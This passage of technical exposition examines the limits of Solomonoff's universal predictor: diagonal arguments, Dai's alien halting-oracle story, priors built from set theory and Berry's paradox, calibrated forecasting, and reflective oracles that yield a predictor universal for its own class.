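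These results count all sequences equally, including those that no natural process might produce. The computable sequences are a meagre set of probability zero, so M can learn all of them and still fail almost everywhere. Belot therefore also considers computable predictors on computable sequences alone. Each such predictor learns infinitely many computable sequences and fails on infinitely many. Ordinary topology cannot distinguish the two sets, since both are countable and include continuations of every finite string.

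They do differ if the second player in the Banach–Mazur game has to follow a computable strategy. A program that can run the predictor can also find the bits it does not favour, so the second player has a computable winning strategy against the set of sequences that the predictor learns. Belot, following Kurt Mehlhorn, calls such a set effectively meagre. The set of all computable sequences is not effectively meagre, because if the second player follows a computable strategy and the first player adds a 0 every turn, the resulting sequence is computable and the first player wins. A computable predictor therefore cannot learn every computable sequence, which gives another proof of Putnam's theorem.

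## The alien's black box: can a fixed prior come to believe in a stronger oracle?

Every predictor discussed so far fails on some sequence that only a stronger oracle can print. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, used a story to ask whether such a predictor could at least come to believe that a stronger oracle exists. Aliens offer to sell Earth black boxes that solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, answering one question per hour. They give away one sample, which nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to buy, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud relies on Solomonoff's predictor, M, which assigns zero probability to the existence of halting oracles. The AI therefore announces that the sample has been right by chance and forbids the purchase.

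Dai concluded that M does not fully capture what people mean by induction. People would doubt the aliens at first, but enough correct answers would convince any doubter.

The zero is correct as a limit. If we list all programs in order and write 1 for each program that stops and 0 for each that doesn't, the resulting sequence is not computable. M's total loss is finite only on computable sequences, so the probability it gives to the opening of this sequence falls towards zero as the opening gets longer. But every finite opening has a positive probability, and the announcement about pure chance does not follow.

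### What a test can establish

A 1998 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *Church-Turing hypothesis*, describes a similar device and argues that no experiment could confirm or refute the claim that the device computes something no program can. This is right, because any finite record of answers agrees with some program, if only one that stores the answers in a table. The aliens' more specific claim, that their box is a halting oracle, would be refuted if the box answered "never stops" for a program that stopped a week later.

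In *Re*, a reply to Dai's story, Finney (2005) worried that the box's success might have a simpler explanation. Nobody knew then whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P equals NP, the box may contain only a fast algorithm for such problems, and it would then pass any test in which people check its solutions. Finney added that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

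Dai (2005), in *Re*, suggested choosing a solution first and building a hard problem around it, such as a route-planning problem whose shortest route the testers already know. This would expose a box that guesses, but not the one Finney described, whose algorithm would also find the planted solution. Dai also pointed out that one could use the box to search for a proof settling whether P equals NP.

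The forum post *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* retells the story, and one of its readers suggested a cleverer test, similar to how someone who has solved chess can answer a series of partly random questions to convince a much weaker player that White can force a win. Another reader replied that a long enough finite computation could always work out which answers the checker would accept. For any test with a fixed limit on the number and length of its questions, a large enough table of correct answers passes exactly as often as a true oracle would, and M gives such tables positive probability.

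### What Solomonoff's predictor expects of the box

Suppose the testers ask, in order, whether each of the first 1,048,576 programs stops. An ordinary program can reproduce all the answers from the number that stop. It runs the programs side by side until that many have stopped, then prints the list of answers. The count takes 21 bits, and about 9 more specify the length of the list. M's total loss is therefore at most about 30 bits, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine, while a coin predictor loses over a million bits. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so M guesses almost all the answers correctly.

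The testers can also choose questions whose answers M cannot predict. A program can approximate Chaitin's Ω from below, so "is Ω greater than 1/2?" is a halting question. If the testers keep halving the interval containing Ω, the box's answers give Ω's binary digits, and M loses about 1 bit on each.

In *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*'s version of the story, the aliens sell a sheet of paper that supposedly lists the first 1,000 digits of Ω. People verify the first few digits and, over generations, a few more. According to the post, M assigns a 50% chance to the next digit being correct no matter how many have been verified, while people grow more and more confident.

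This is true only if the sheet is not part of M's data. If it is, "each check agrees with the sheet" is a computable rule. A predictor that gives probability 1/2 to every digit on the sheet and probability 1 to every later agreement loses 1,000 bits on the sheet and nothing on the checks. M's regret against this predictor is bounded, and M cannot lose much less than 1,000 bits on the sheet, so its total loss on the checks is bounded too. For example, suppose a mixture gives weight 1/1024 to the rule and the rest to the hypothesis that checks agree with the sheet half the time. After 20 agreements, it gives the next one a probability of about 0.9995.

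A later post on the forum LessWrong describes the members of Solomonoff's mixture as maps, meaning methods of reasoning rather than candidate worlds. In its example, an orb in space emits the digits of Ω. No computable reasoner can predict the digits, but M can use the digits already emitted to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove. One reader objected that M would treat the orb's past successes as coincidence. This objection fails because M must predict about as well as any program that, like the rival above, treats the digits as random and still relies on them.

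Bauwens and Kuznetsov show how quickly this can happen. They consider a series of arbitrary inputs and a fixed program that computes a label from each one. For the box, each input is a question together with the box's answer, and the label is the outcome of the check. If the program has k bits and runs within a fixed computable time limit, normalised M's squared errors on the labels total at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴, whatever produces the inputs. Their own example is sorting films into colour and black-and-white. The rule should be easy to learn, although nobody knows what a realistic probability distribution over films would look like.

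A predictor in the guard's position would therefore come to expect the box to pass its next test.

### Stronger machines and a prior from set theory

One repair is to base the prior on a machine with a halting oracle, as M₁ does. M₁ gives positive probability to the box's full series of answers. But if the aliens return with a box that solves the halting problem for machines that use the first box, M₁ gives that claim probability zero. As Dai saw, the same happens whatever type of computer the prior uses, because every oracle has a stronger one, its Turing jump.

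Dai had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by using set theory, the language in which mathematicians can state almost everything they study. In this prior, each description of an object in that language adds n^(−l) to the object's weight, where l is the description's length and n is the number of symbols in the alphabet. No description may be the beginning of another, or the weights would add up to infinity. An end marker can ensure this. The oracles 0′, 0^(ω) and Kleene's O all have finite definitions, so they get positive weight.

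The set-theoretic prior fails on a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, no formula in the language defines the set of its true sentences. The proof follows the one for the halting problem:

1. Number the formulas that express a property of a whole number.
2. If the language could define truth, some formula, say number j, would express the property "formula number n is not true of n".
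3. Formula j would then be true of j exactly if it was not true of j, which is a contradiction.

The device's list of answers therefore has no finite description in the language, so the prior gives it zero weight. Dai thought such a device very unlikely but not impossible.

No formula of set theory can define the prior either. If one could, the usual sequence built to defeat the prior would have a finite description and so a positive weight. The prior would then have to learn to predict that sequence, which is a contradiction.

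In 2012 Dai put the argument from Tarski's theorem first on a list of open problems about Solomonoff induction, this time with second-order logic in place of set theory. Yudkowsky replied that the choice of logic was not to blame, since for any collection of languages, the definition of truth for all of them together lies outside the collection. Dai's list also asks:

- whether Solomonoff's predictor is good enough in practice despite these arguments
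- whether its dependence on a universal machine makes complexity subjective
- whether it is an ideal or only an approximation to one
- how to apply it to experiences that are not strings of symbols
- what it implies about questions such as whether we live in a simulation.

### The first string that a prior neglects

In May 2009 Dai gave an argument that does not depend on a particular language. It adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number that no phrase of under twenty words defines". That phrase has only twelve words, yet it seems to define the number.

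For any prior P over finite strings, let x be the first string to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. The definition of x is a short description of it, so a universal prior should give x a much higher probability. P doesn't, so P is not universal.

"First" in this argument must mean first when strings are ordered by length and then alphabetically. Dictionary order doesn't work, because a set such as 1, 01, 001, … has no first member in that order. Also, the description of x includes a description of P, so if P is very complicated, the threshold has to be even lower.

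The argument does not reveal an inconsistency in Solomonoff's prior, because that prior gives weight to programs that print x, and the description of x is not such a program. Dai replied that physics might allow someone to build a device that finds x. The argument is therefore convincing only to those who think every short description should count, even one that no program can follow.

The AI researcher Abram Demski asked whether the paradox depends on favouring short descriptions or follows from dominance alone. Dai answered with a second prior, P′, that P does not dominate. For each n, P′ gives probability 1/3ⁿ to the first string whose probability under P is below 1/3^^^n. Every other string gets c times its probability under P, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1.

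As stated, this definition can give one string several probabilities. Suppose P gives the very first string a probability of 10^(−13). That is below 1/3^^^1, which is 1/3, and also below 1/3^^^2, which is about 1.3 × 10^(−13). The string should then have a probability of both 1/3 and 1/9. The following version avoids the problem, and it doesn't need such enormous numbers:

1. For n = 1, 2, 3, …, let xₙ be the first string with P(xₙ) < 4^(−n). One always exists, because at most 4ⁿ strings can have a higher probability.
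2. Let Q give xₙ the probability 2^(−n) for each n, adding these amounts together if the same string serves for several n.
3. Let P′ = ½P + ½Q.

The probabilities in Q add up to 1, so P′ is a proper prior if P is. P′ gives xₙ a probability of at least 2^(−n−1), more than 2^(n−1) times what P gives it. At n = 20, P gives x₂₀ a probability of less than one in a trillion, while P′ gives it at least one in 2.1 million. The ratio grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′, although P′ dominates P.

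Dai placed P′ at most one level above P in Tarski's hierarchy, in which each language can define truth for the one below. Often P′ is definable at the same level as P, because steps 1 to 3 use only P, arithmetic and the phrase "the first string with". Any ordinary language that defines P therefore also defines P′, so no prior definable in such a language can dominate all the others definable in it. A mixture of all these priors is definable one level up, but the same construction defeats it there.

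The extra level matters for Solomonoff's prior. A program can approximate the prior's probabilities from below, but a halting oracle is needed to recognise that one of them stays below 4^(−n). P′ is therefore outside the class that Solomonoff's prior dominates.

### Whether the neglected string is well defined

Demski first thought that x might be ill-defined, because a truly universal P would have to refer to every level of Tarski's hierarchy, leaving x no level of its own. Dai answered that x is well defined for any particular well-defined P. The construction supports Dai's answer, since each step works for any prior that gives every string a definite probability. Demski's objection applies only to a single P meant to cover everything definable. Demski accepted that such a prior would not be well defined by its own standards, and expected any solution to the older paradoxes of truth to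 apply to this one too.

Dai then looked for a counterpart in logic to Yudkowsky's defence of M, and suggested a language containing every truth that a computable mind can prove. Demski objected that every true sentence is an axiom of some computable system. The language would therefore contain every truth that a finite sentence can state, and the difficulty would be knowing which axioms are true. A mixture can include all computable predictors because the data reduce the weight of the bad ones, but data can't do the same for the many false axioms that never lead to an observable error.

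### Beliefs that no forecast expresses

Yudkowsky defends M on the grounds that it competes with computable reasoners and does not have to contain the true world. A computable person who trusts the aliens can beat M's forecasts about the box by at most a fixed number of bits. Demski noted that this defence does not single out M, because other uncomputable priors dominate it. One could partly approximate even a prior that is not limit computable, for instance by using a theorem prover to show that particular descriptions converge.

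Dai's complaint, though, was about belief in the oracle, not forecasts. A reader of *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* replied that M has no beliefs about the external world, only about future observations. Another pointed out that programs in the mixture can reason about halting oracles. Such a program can gain nearly all the mixture's weight. But a program that assumes the box is right only about programs up to a trillion bits long may make the same forecasts, and no test anyone could complete would then distinguish the two.

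The people in the story also give zero probability to the box always being right, if their forecasts are computable and consistent. A computable measure can give positive probability to a single infinite sequence only if that sequence is computable, so the product of their forecasts of the box's answers tends to zero, as it does for M. Somebody who says "there is a 50% chance that this box is always right" is expressing a belief that their own forecasts do not imply. This weakens Dai's case against M as a predictor, but it leaves open whether a theory of induction should also cover such beliefs.

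### The Busy Beaver numbers in unary

Dai's example of a person beating M is a sequence built from the busy beaver numbers: BB(1) 1s, a 0, BB(2) 1s, a 0, and so on. In Dai's account, as each run of 1s gets longer, the probability M assigns to another 0 ever appearing approaches zero, while a person who recognises the sequence keeps that probability above some fixed level.

M does better on this sequence than the account suggests. A program only slightly longer than N bits can print a number at least as large as the running time of every N-bit program that stops, and that number is enough to work out BB(1) to BB(N). M's total loss up to the Nth 0 is therefore at most about N bits, with a correction that grows like log N, which averages to at most about 1 bit per 0. So in the long run, M gives at least about three-quarters of the 0s a probability of at least 1/16 at the exact step where they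 occur.

The run lengths in Dai's 2009 betting game, BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on, are much harder to predict. Given BB(64), specifying BB(128) takes about 64 more bits. By the end of the run of BB(128) 1s, M's probability that the next bit is 0 should be roughly 2^(−64), apart from smaller corrections.

But a person who refuses to let this probability fall does even worse. Suppose the person's forecasts are computable and consistent, and always imply at least a 50% chance of another 0:

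1. A program can find a number of steps within which the forecasts give a 0 a probability above 1/4.
2. If only 1s appear in those steps, the person loses at least log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.
3. The program can then find a second such stretch, a third and so on, up to 4^k of them.
4. The program needs little more than the earlier runs, which take about 2^(k−1) bits to describe. For large k, the run of BB(2^k) 1s is therefore longer than all the stretches together.

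The person loses at least 0.415 × 4^k bits on that run, while M's total loss by the end of the run is about 2^k bits. If k = 10 is large enough, the person loses more than 435,000 bits on the run, and M's total loss is about 1,000.

The person can avoid this loss by assigning 0 a probability that shrinks quickly with each step. These probabilities then add up to a small number, which the chance of ever seeing a 0 cannot exceed. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility in answer to Dai's original example, suggesting that the person could be certain that a 0 is coming but expect it later than any number one could name. Recognising the sequence therefore gives no advantage if the forecasts must be consistent.

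An agent using M might still incur a loss in the betting game, which pays 2^(−100) for every bet on 1 and 1 for a correct bet on 0. The agent bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100). The person cannot compute the run lengths but can prove that always betting on 1 pays more than always betting on 0. Dai takes this to show that a computable reasoner can make decisions with a prior it cannot compute.

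M's dominance limits how much the agent loses on these bets. Specifying the current run's number, j, is enough to turn any program for the earlier runs into one that then prints 1s forever. M therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−c)/j² to the current run never ending, for some constant c. The agent then loses at most about 0.7 × (2 log₂ j + c) in total by wrongly betting on 0 during the run. In the eighth run that limit is about 4.2 + 0.7c, while the person collects BB(128)/2^100. Over infinitely many runs, the agent's shortfall may grow without limit, though Dai does not prove this. As a share of the winnings, however, the shortfall shrinks toward zero.

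Dai expected the objection that M's mistakes become rare too quickly, and suggested a slower sequence. Each run has the smallest length that no program of up to 100 bits can print when given the earlier runs. There are fewer than 2^101 such programs, so no run is longer than 2^101. Always betting on 1 then earns at most about 2 per run, and always betting on 0 earns 1, so it is no longer clear that the person should bet on 1. The example is also less natural than it looks, because it is another adversarial sequence. M's probabilities depend on program lengths, so each 0 comes at roughly the point where M's probability for it first drops below the level at which the agent would bet on it.

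### What the box is worth to its owner

Dai also asked whether a person could beat M with the help of an uncomputable device. In the discussion under *does solomonoff always win*, Dai proposed a game in which the players may query an oracle before predicting the next digit of Ω. The person computes each digit and is always right, while M's forecasts stay near 1/2.

The person wins because only the person has the box. If M's data also include the box's answers, M learns to predict the digits, because "the next digit is the one the box has just given" is a computable rule. Dai noted that an AI with Solomonoff's prior might do better if the oracle were a natural part of its environment. M only forecasts, so another part of the AI would have to choose useful questions for the box.

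A computer connected to a genuine box is a machine with 0′. Its owner can find M(x) to within 1/1,000 by asking ten questions of the form "is M(x) greater than this number?", which takes ten hours at the aliens' rate. The owner can therefore run M, print the sequence that defeats it, and predict that sequence perfectly. Twenty questions are enough to find exactly how many of the first 1,048,575 programs stop. An ordinary computer can then identify which ones stop, although it may have to wait unimaginably long for the last of them.

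A predictor can learn some of this without the box. Lattimore and colleagues consider a sequence of programs that each print at least one bit, with each program followed by the first bit it prints. Normalised M learns to predict those first bits, even though no program can decide in general whether another program will ever print anything.

The box does not let its owner predict the digits of Ω before asking for them. It also does not let the owner check every "never stops" answer, because some of those answers have no proof in the owner's axioms. If the owner uses the box to run a predictor that computes definite forecasts, anyone who knows how the predictor works and has a second box can print a sequence that defeats it.

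## Predictors that randomise: calibrated forecasting and reflective oracles

Each adversary so far computes the predictor's forecast and then writes the bit to which the forecast assigns the lower probability. This requires the forecast to be a definite number that the adversary can find in advance. A predictor that tosses a coin before announcing each forecast can pass a long-run test called calibration on every sequence, although it still fails to learn some computable ones. If the oracle can toss coins, one predictor can match everything that machines with that oracle generate, including the output of machines built to defeat it.

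### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. The statistician Philip Dawid studied this property in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Some forecasters never give the same forecast twice, so *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) groups forecasts into intervals. Rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. If infinitely many days have a forecast between, say, 65% and 75%, the average of outcome minus forecast over those days must approach zero, and the same must hold for every other interval.

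Dawid proved that forecasters who use Bayes' rule must expect, with probability 1 under their own prior, to be calibrated. But the weather may not follow that prior. Dawid thought it "doubtful although not impossible" that some prior would be calibrated on every sequence, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. An opponent who controls the weather and sees each forecast x can make any forecast that keeps recurring wrong. If x is at most 50%, the opponent makes it rain with probability x + 50%, and otherwise with probability 100% − x. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

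Oakes's rule does not make every forecaster who avoids repetition miscalibrated. If the forecasts approach 50% from above (60%, 55%, 53% and so on), the opponent's probabilities approach 50% from below, and the forecaster ends up calibrated. Dawid published a different proof in the same year. In the simplest version, which V'yugin sets out, it rains if the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. This version has no such exception.

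This is Putnam's construction, with a forecast of exactly 50% followed by a 0. Every day with a forecast below 50% is wet and every other day is dry, so in each group the average outcome differs from the average forecast by at least 1/2. At least one group is infinite. Against Laplace's rule, the construction gives 010101…. Here the forecasts average almost 1/2 over all days and half the days are wet, so the failure appears only when we sort the days by forecast.

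### Hiding the forecast behind a coin

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather, and prove that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated to any desired accuracy, whatever the opponent does. In an example from Hart (2015), the forecaster tosses a fair coin and announces 25% or 60% depending on the result. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the usual version of the game in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. The opponent sees everything except the coin, so they may know that the forecast will be either 25% or 60%, but they have to choose the weather before finding out which.

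One simple method shows why this is enough. The forecaster announces only multiples of 10%. For each of these eleven forecasts, the forecaster keeps a record of its gap, which is the frequency of rain on the days that received it, minus the forecast itself. The gap counts as zero for a forecast not yet used. Each day, the forecaster does the following:

1. Find two neighbouring forecasts such that the lower one's gap is zero or positive and the upper one's is zero or negative. Such a pair always exists, because the gap at 0% cannot be negative and the gap at 100% cannot be positive.
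2. If either gap is zero, announce that forecast.
3. Otherwise choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

For example, suppose it has rained on 46% of the days given 40% and on 48% of the days given 50%. The gaps are +0.06 and −0.02, so the forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. To see whether a day tends to widen the gaps, multiply each gap by the outcome minus the forecast and take the average over the coin:

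- If it rains, the result is ¼ × 0.06 × 0.6 − ¾ × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0015.
- If it stays dry, the result is −¼ × 0.06 × 0.4 + ¾ × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0015.

The opponent's choice makes no difference. The result is small because the two forecasts are only 10 points apart. A finer grid makes it smaller, so the forecaster can make the long-run average of the squared gaps as small as desired.

Hart showed in 1995 that calibration also follows from the minimax theorem of game theory. V'yugin reproduces an argument of this kind by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer, in which an opponent chooses whether it rains and a sceptic bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply. If the forecaster knew the opponent's probability of choosing rain, announcing it would give the sceptic an expected gain of zero. The minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised forecast can keep the expected gain at most slightly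 above zero, whatever the opponent chooses. Vovk and Shafer use this to get forecasts that pass any countable set of well-behaved statistical tests, including calibration.

The forecaster must use ever more closely spaced values. V'yugin considers a forecaster who always randomises over values at least some fixed distance Δ apart. The opponent makes the day dry if the forecast is more likely than not to exceed 50%, and wet otherwise. If the days are split into those with forecasts above 50% and the rest, then in one of the two groups the total error divided by the number of days so far keeps returning to about Δ/4 or more, which is 2.5 percentage points for a 10% grid. The forecaster needs little randomness, however. V'yugin credits Sham Kakade and Dean Foster with a method that computes a definite forecast and then rounds it at random to a nearby value.

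### How little calibration promises

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One announces 100% and 0% in turn and is always right. The other announces 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a log loss of 1 bit a day and never learns the pattern 101010…. Foster and Hart doubt that calibration is a good test of expertise, since anyone can guarantee it without knowing anything about the weather.

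Randomising does not help with log loss. Suppose a predictor gives the next bit a 0.25 or 0.60 probability of being 1, with equal chances, and the bit is 1. Its loss is 2 bits or about 0.74 bits, an average of 1.37. A predictor that announced the mean forecast, 0.425, would lose only 1.23. Announcing the mean never loses more on average, because lowering a forecast adds more loss than raising it by the same amount removes. An adversary can therefore compute the predictor's mean forecast at each step and write the bit with the lower mean probability. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit per step on average, apart from small approximation errors. If the predictor is a program that flips coins, this sequence is computable, so Putnam's proof still applies.

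The adversary succeeds because it can compute the mean forecast without seeing the predictor's coin flips. Its situation would be different if computing the forecast required querying an oracle that might itself answer at random.

### Questions about machines that use the same oracle

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the game of matching pennies, which is essentially Hibbard's game between a predictor and an evader. One player wins if the two choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs that know each other's code and try to simulate each other, neither finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about programs that don't use an oracle, and both players now use one. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle.

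The machines read a string, may toss coins and consult the oracle, and then print a bit or run forever. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define the oracle as follows, here for bits:

- **Query.** A query consists of a machine T, a string x and a fraction p. It asks whether T's probability of printing 1 after reading x is above p.
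- **Threshold rule.** For each T and x there is a number q. The oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q.
- **Boundary.** If p equals q, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. It decides afresh each time, even if the query is the same.

If T always prints a bit, q must equal the probability that T prints 1. An oracle that satisfies these rules for all machines and strings is called reflective.

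Now consider a machine that asks whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, and then does the opposite. It prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. (By a theorem of Kleene, a program can obtain its own code, so it can ask this.) Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability a. The machine then prints 1 with probability 1 − a:

- If 1 − a is above 1/2, the oracle has to answer yes every time. Then a = 1 and the machine never prints 1, which is a contradiction.
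- If 1 − a is below 1/2, the oracle has to answer no every time. Then a = 0 and the machine always prints 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − a is exactly 1/2, the query is at the boundary and the oracle may answer yes with any probability, including 1/2.

The oracle therefore answers yes and no equally often, the machine prints each bit half the time, and this breaks no rule. If the machine asked about 0.3 instead, it would print 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time. An oracle that always gave the same answer would need a = 0 or a = 1, and both fail.

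A consistent answer exists for any machine that asks one such question about itself, whatever it does with the reply. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". If the machine prints 1 with probability at least p when a = 1, then "yes" is consistent. If it prints 1 with probability at most p when a = 0, then "no" is consistent. Otherwise, its probability of printing 1 is above p when a = 0 and below p when a = 1. This probability varies continuously with a, so it equals p for some a, and the oracle is allowed any a in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that consistent answers exist for all machines and all queries at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

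### Machines that run forever

Some machines have a positive probability of printing nothing. Suppose that, after some string, a machine prints 1 with probability 1/2, prints 0 with probability 1/6, and otherwise runs forever. The definition then requires q to be between 1/2 and 5/6. The oracle's answers must fit one particular q in this range, which divides the missing 1/3 between the two bits. If q is 0.7, the completed machine prints 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. These two probabilities always add up to 1, so every machine yields a proper measure.

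A machine with the oracle can compute these completed forecasts by repeatedly halving an interval. It queries the oracle on whether q is above 1/2, then on whether q is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer. After ten queries, the interval containing q has width 1/1,024. If a threshold equals q, either answer leaves q at an end of the remaining interval, so the search still succeeds. The search cannot get stuck, because it never runs T.

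When an ordinary program fails to print a bit, the halting oracle or an oracle of PA degree can be used to fill it in. Neither oracle can do this for all the machines that use it, since one of those machines could then compute its own filled-in answer and print the opposite bit. A reflective oracle can fill in the missing bits for all the machines that use it, and a machine programmed to print the opposite of its own answer prints a random bit. A program can therefore list all these machines, and every entry defines a measure. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the list includes every computable measure, whichever reflective oracle is chosen.

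### A universal predictor that belongs to its own class

Fix a reflective oracle O and let ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … be the measures on the list. The mixture

ξ(x) = ½ ν₁(x) + ¼ ν₂(x) + ⅛ ν₃(x) + …

dominates them all. A machine with O can compute ξ(x) to any accuracy. The list includes the uniform measure, so ξ(x) is never zero and the machine can also compute ξ's forecasts. It can then print a 1 with the probability that ξ gives to a 1. This machine is on the list, so ξ is one of the measures it dominates.

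Solomonoff's M also belongs to the class it dominates, but no program can compute its forecasts, and the same mismatch occurs with every deterministic oracle. Sterkenburg proved that no level of the arithmetical hierarchy contains a predictor universal for that level. The class of measures that machines with O can compute is not a level of that hierarchy, and it does contain a predictor universal for itself.

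Wyeth and colleagues prove more than this. They allow the weights to be numbers that a machine can only approximate from below, such as weights based on the length of the shortest description. As with M, approximations of such a mixture's forecasts may then go up or down. Wyeth and colleagues get round this with a machine Q that refers to its own completed probabilities:

1. For a string x and a bit b, Q approximates from below the weighted sum of all the measures' probabilities for x followed by b.
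2. Q divides this by the probability that its own completed version gives to x. It finds that number by asking the oracle about Q, without running Q.
3. The denominator is now computable, so the ratio only rises. Q prints b with this probability, and the oracle assigns whatever is left over.

The product of the completed forecasts gives each string at least as much probability as the weighted sum does. The completed Q therefore dominates the class and belongs to it. Wyeth and colleagues wanted such a mixture for games, where it lets each player hold beliefs that include the others' best strategies. They prove that players with these beliefs come close to an equilibrium in repeated games.

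### Rivals built from the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum studies a predictor of this kind, with weights based on description length. A machine with O can compute ξ's forecasts, so it can also change some of them and keep the rest, which gives another predictor in the class. If a k-bit program specifies the changes, ξ's regret against the changed predictor is at most k + C bits on every sequence, where the constant C does not depend on the program.

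ξ learns a pattern that ordinary M can fail to learn, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before. A rival predictor can copy ξ's forecasts for the odd-numbered bits and give each repetition probability 1. On any sequence with this pattern, the rival has the same loss as ξ on the odd-numbered bits and no loss on the repeated ones. ξ's total loss on the repeated bits is therefore at most k + C bits, whatever process produces the odd-numbered bits. If k + C is 60, ξ predicts at most 60 repetitions wrongly in the whole infinite sequence. M has no such guarantee because a rival built from M's forecasts may lie outside M's class.

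This bound is also stronger than any possible for normalised M. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found that the sum of normalised M's errors on the selected bits can exceed any fixed number, even for a simple rule. For ξ, the forecasts for the selected bits fall short of 1 by a total of at most (k + C) ln 2, or about 42 in the example.

A rule can also leave the probabilities partly open. It might say only that the chance of a 1 is between 0.6 and 0.8 after two equal bits, and say nothing after two different ones. Kusum lets the rule give a computable lower and upper limit for each possible past. Here the rival moves ξ's forecast to the nearest permitted value, so a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.8. Suppose the data come from any source that respects the limits, whether or not a machine could compute it. Kusum proves that the squared distances between ξ's forecasts and the permitted range, added up over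 all time, have an expected total of at most

(k + C) × ln 2 / 2.

If k + C is 100, this bound is about 34.7. Each forecast that misses the permitted range by more than 0.1 contributes more than 0.01, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 3,470. With probability 1, the forecasts' distance from the range tends to zero. Setting the two limits equal gives a rule with exact probabilities. For example, every odd bit could be a fair coin flip while an adversary chooses the even bits. Kusum also extends the theorem to events spread over the next several bits.

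In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy used a purpose-built forecaster to prove convergence for a wider range of partly specified models than Kusum's theorem covers. Kusum's theorem, however, applies to the universal predictor itself and bounds its errors.

### Calibration without a coin

ξ is also calibrated, in a certain sense, on every sequence. Suppose that it gave a 1 a probability of 0.70 on infinitely many steps, and that 80% of those bits were 1s. A rival could copy ξ everywhere else and forecast 0.75 on those steps. It would gain

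0.8 × log₂(0.75/0.70) + 0.2 × log₂(0.25/0.30) ≈ 0.027 bits

per step on average. After 10,000 such steps, the rival would be about 270 bits ahead, and its lead would keep growing. But the rival is in the class, so its lead over ξ can never exceed a fixed bound.

In Kusum's proof, each step has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the forecast. If the weights add up to infinity, the weighted average of outcome minus forecast tends to zero. This holds whatever the source of the data, because the proof uses only the regret bound.

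This is consistent with Dawid and Oakes, even though ξ's forecasts are definite numbers, announced without tossing a coin. The rival has to compute the weight from approximations of the forecast, so the weight must change gradually as the forecast changes. Forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%, for example, get almost the same weight. Dawid's sequence can't be built this way, because it depends on separating forecasts just below 50% from those at 50% or just above.

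### Storing the whole class in the forecasts

Kusum also asks whether a universal predictor's forecasts are enough to compute every measure in its class. Dominance alone does not ensure this. For any predictor that gives every string positive probability, Kusum constructs a second predictor whose probabilities are all within a factor of 2 of the first one's, but which no program can compute from the first one's forecasts.

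A small change to ξ produces a universal predictor whose forecasts are enough. The change affects only the forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. After each of these strings, the new predictor encodes one forecast r from one measure in the class by giving a 1 the probability 1/3 + r/3. For example, a forecast of 0.75 becomes about 0.583, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.75.

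No sequence begins with two of these strings, so the change affects at most one forecast on any sequence. It adds at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to the loss, and the new predictor still dominates the class. Reading the stored forecasts generally requires looking up what the predictor would forecast after pasts that never happen. Kusum leaves open whether ξ's own forecasts are already enough.

### The halting oracle against the reflective predictor

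ξ dominates every measure that a machine with O can generate, but a deterministic device that knows O's answer probabilities can still defeat it. For some reflective oracles, the halting oracle 0′ is such a device. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved in 2016 that there is a limit-computable reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues give a version of the proof, which works by searching through finite tables:

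1. At stage k, a table gives rough answer probabilities for the first k queries, in multiples of 2^(−k).
2. The program runs the machines in those queries for k steps and rejects the table if its entries already break the rules.
3. It extends an acceptable table to stage k + 1, changing the old entries only slightly. If no acceptable extension exists, it goes back and tries another table.

Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program returns to it only finitely often. The program's tables eventually settle, and their limit is a reflective oracle.

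Let O be this oracle. By the Limit Lemma, a machine with 0′ can compute O's answer probabilities to any accuracy. It can then find ξ's forecasts by the halving search, taking each answer to be yes if the estimated probability of yes is above 1/2. Away from the boundary, the true probability is 0 or 1, so a rough estimate gives the right answer. At the boundary, either answer is acceptable.

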